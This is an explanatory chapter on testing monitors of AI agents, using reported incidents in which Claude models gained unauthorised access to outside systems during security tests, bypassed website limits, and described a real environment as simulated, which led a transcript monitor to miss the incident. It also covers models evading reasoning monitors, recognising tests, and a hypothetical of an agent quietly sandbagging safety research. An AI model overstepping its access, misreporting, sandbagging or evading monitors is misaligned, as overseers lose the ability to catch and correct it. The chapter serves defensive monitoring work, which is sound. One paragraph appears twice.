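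## Testing whether the monitor works

Operators usually investigate after an alarm or a complaint. A long period without either is harder to interpret, because the agent may be behaving well or the monitor may be missing faults. To find out, the operator can check that the monitor covers every session, plant sessions with known faults, reread sessions that were not flagged, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

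### Does the monitor see all the traffic?

The operator should compare the number of sessions the monitor scored with an independent count, such as billing records, preferably separately for each product and each route to the model. If a route with 50 sessions a day disappeared from the monitor's count, a daily total of 1,000 would fall by only 5%, which could pass for ordinary variation.

A lack of flags is also a warning sign. With 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the judge in the running example flags about 21 sessions a day, or about one a day on a route with 50 sessions. If the monitor is working, the chance of a week without a flag on that route is less than 1 in 1,000. A quicker check is to test every route daily with a harmless session that should always raise a flag.

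Anthropic overlooked a gap of this kind for eleven months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that the company's filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so there were no flags to review.

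Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely.

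These were mostly conversations, not agent runs, but a single setting could disable an agent monitor in the same way. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. An operator should therefore use billing or network records to list its routes, since the monitor's configuration may omit the same routes the monitor misses.

### The search that missed an incident

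A search of past runs can have gaps too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

Anthropic began looking for incidents in July, after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts in which a model had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

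The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs and training runs. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that passed the filter. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe or worse.

Finding four known incidents again is a fairly weak test of the search. A search with only a 50% chance of finding each one would still find all four about 6% of the time. The second stage also couldn't find anything in the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage had filtered out. Reading a random sample of those would help show whether the first stage missed anything.

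### Planting known cases

Most operators have too few real incidents to measure a monitor's sensitivity, so they need to simulate some. In the running example, the operator could copy 50 past sessions, add an out-of-scope change to each log, and feed five a day into the monitor without telling the reviewers. If the monitor flags 40 of the 50, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. The operator must remove the planted sessions from the daily count, which could otherwise rise from 14 to 19.

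The planted changes should include some that are hard to detect, such as edits made by a subagent, late in a long session or through a new tool. A monitor might catch 95% of obvious changes and 40% of hard-to-detect ones, so its overall score would depend on the mix the operator planted. Reporting the two detection rates separately avoids this problem.

Each planted case should also go through the whole process, including human review. If the monitor covers 95% of sessions, the judge flags 80% of the affected sessions it receives, and reviewers accept 90% of correct flags, the process catches only $0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 68\%$ of affected sessions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff wrongly dismissed some automated flags on faulty training environments, which therefore stayed in use longer.

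Editing a log tests the monitor without running the agent. Testing the monitor and agent together is harder because the agent may recognise the test, as it may with probe tasks. The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated, and that the evaluator Apollo Research concluded its tests of the model were less informative as a result.

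### Replaying real incidents

Real incidents are more realistic than edited logs. Anthropic tested its monitors on the transcripts of three of the four incidents, with these results:

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack classifiers from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before they run | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
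| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have flagged it, mainly because the model described the harm |

Anthropic also has new live monitors that block attempts to leave a test environment, and these caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they also need testing on cases their designers had not seen.

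The cyberattack classifiers' perfect score is also limited because they reacted to the task instructions, which described an attack exercise. They still flagged more than 40% of turns when tested on the models' actions alone. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers or auto mode in security tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. Replaying incidents measures only how many a monitor catches, so the operator also has to run the monitor on harmless sessions to count false alarms.

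The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. With the internal research model, the reasoning revealed the incident, while the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. It is therefore safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either run raises a flag.

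Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its incident, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1% of actions, described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72%, and ignored the question for 27%. These percentages aren't fully comparable, because the separate copies had to answer a direct question. But when the model did address the question in the original run, it was nearly always wrong.

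A judge that reads the whole run may adopt the agent's mistaken assumption. A judge that reads only single outputs is less exposed to that assumption and can help decide whether a system is real, but it can't decide whether an edit was in scope because it doesn't see the user's request.

Asking the agent about its own actions is a poor substitute for either judge. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about what it had done, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when promised that operators wouldn't read the answer.

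Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them partly to misaligned behaviour and considers them serious. It says the models stayed focused on their assigned tasks, never tried to hide evidence of their actions, and are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

### Rereading sessions that raised no flag

Planted cases test only the faults that the operator thought of. To look for others, people can read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor didn't flag. If a share $p$ of these sessions are affected, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

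$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If people read 300 unflagged sessions and find no misses, the missed share could still be as high as 1%. With about 979 unflagged sessions a day, that would be almost 10 missed sessions a day. The judge in the running example misses about three a day, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 42% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 sessions with no misses found. By the same formula, when Anthropic's staff read 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no misuse, the rate could still have been almost 10%.

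Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by reading more long sessions. The monitor misses a problem in about 2 of the roughly 190 unflagged long sessions each day, so a long session is almost four times as likely to reveal a miss as a randomly chosen unflagged one. Some short sessions should stay in the sample in case the monitor has a fault that affects only those. Mixing in flagged sessions without identifying them also helps keep reviewers from expecting every session to be harmless.

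### How long rare events take to appear

Some events, such as the agent deleting a customer's database, are so serious that the operator wants to know about even one. Suppose this happens in one of every 100,000 sessions. At 1,000 sessions a day, that is once every 100 days on average. If the monitor misses half of these events, catching the first one takes 200 days on average, with a 5% chance of taking about 600 days or longer.

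If the monitor has sensitivity $Se$ and catches nothing in $n$ sessions, the upper bound on the rate is about $3/(n \cdot Se)$.

| Days with nothing caught | Upper bound if the monitor catches every event | Upper bound if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

These bounds assume that the sessions are independent and the rate stays the same. An operator who changes models every 60 days sees only 60,000 sessions with each model. Even with a perfect monitor, live data alone could not show that a model's rate was below 1 in 20,000. The operator also can't expect to notice a change in such a rate. Over a year, they would expect about four events at the original rate and seven if it doubled, so each event needs its own investigation.

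Monitoring only a sample of sessions makes the wait for the first catch much longer: 2,000 days on average if the monitor reads 10% of sessions and catches half the events in them. Anthropic says that, before the incidents, it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to nearly all its internal use of agents.

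Labelling errors matter even more for events this rare. At 99.9% specificity, the monitor raises about one false flag a day, or 200 for each real event it catches. At 99%, it raises about 2,000 for each real event, and a reviewer who has dismissed that many false flags may well dismiss the real one too.

### Measuring the delay

For each planted case, the operator should record when the event happened, when the alarm went off and when someone acted. The share of planted cases caught within an hour, a day and a week is a better measure than the average detection time, which leaves out the cases the monitor missed. For example, a monitor that flags 40 of 50 planted cases could have an average detection time of two hours even though it missed the other ten.

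Measuring only response time can make an incident look like a success even when detection was slow. In another incident in Anthropic's August risk report, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that they had this access for several weeks before someone outside the company alerted Anthropic. Anthropic then contained the use of its most capable affected model within 90 minutes.

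The fourth incident in Anthropic's September assessment happened in January and came to light in August. The runs in the four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor would have had many chances to intervene if it checked them every hour, but none if it waited for finished transcripts.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Reviewing a run afterwards can reveal actions that take effect immediately, such as submitting a form, but too late to stop them. Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, which prevents these actions even if a monitor misses them.

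An alarm for a change in the daily rate needs a different test. The operator can replay past logs, add nine affected sessions a day from a random date onwards, and count the days until the alarm goes off. In the running example, CUSUM should take about 2.4 days on average. The operator should add the extra sessions gradually in some replays, since a moving baseline can absorb a slow change, and add none in others to count false alarms.

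### Behaviour visible only in comparison

Some behaviour is almost impossible to recognise in a single run. Suppose an agent quietly does worse work on some subjects, such as AI safety research. An operator could test for this with matched coding tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. In this invented example, the agent completes 10% of the graded items when the work is described as safety research, and 16% when it is described as research on improving AI capabilities. A monitor that reads one run at a time could easily miss the gap, because each failed run looks like an ordinary failure at a hard task.

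An honest failure and a deliberate one can leave nearly identical transcripts. Suppose that describing items as safety research turns some successes into failures but never the reverse. Of 100 items described this way, about 90 fail, but 84 of those would have failed anyway. A failed item picked at random would then have only a 1 in 15 chance of being one where the description made the difference. The transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done under the other description, so even a careful reviewer may be unable to tell which failures were deliberate.

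The comparison would need about 490 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the required number would be higher in practice. Running the same tasks under both descriptions helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

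A matched test shows that the description matters, but not why. The agent might object to the work without saying so, or the wording of one description might make the task harder to understand. Rewording the descriptions and repeating the test would help separate these explanations.

Matched tests also help when an agent might hide its intentions from a judge. OpenAI found that models in the Astra class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. Its evaluations also suggest that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Matched tests compare results, so they don't rely on reading the agent's reasoning, but they can still fail if the agent recognises the test and performs equally well under both descriptions.

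In the running example, the operator could give the coding agent the same repair task twice, changing only the customer's name or the stated purpose of the software. The operator has to choose in advance what to vary, so a matched test can miss a gap that depends on something else.

### Outside review

People who build a monitor may test it only on the faults they designed it to catch, so someone else should choose at least some of the planted cases. An outside reviewer can also check whether the monitor's results support the operator's conclusions.

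A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the operator's methods would often produce it even when the risk is high. Suppose they produce it 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. The finding then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$.

The doubt about detection matters because a reassuring result is weak evidence if the same methods would often produce it even when the risk is high. Suppose they produce a low risk estimate 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A low estimate would then raise the odds that the risk is low by a factor of only $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$.

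The terms of a review matter too. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this one, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change before publication.

In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the company said the change reflected uncertainty after the incidents and that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic had also asked a Claude model with access to internal messages, documents and code to review a draft of the report. The model described the draft as largely faithful but one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic accepted the criticism. The review was a useful extra check, but it was not independent because the report was about Claude models.

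Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access for a separate investigation of the four security incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.
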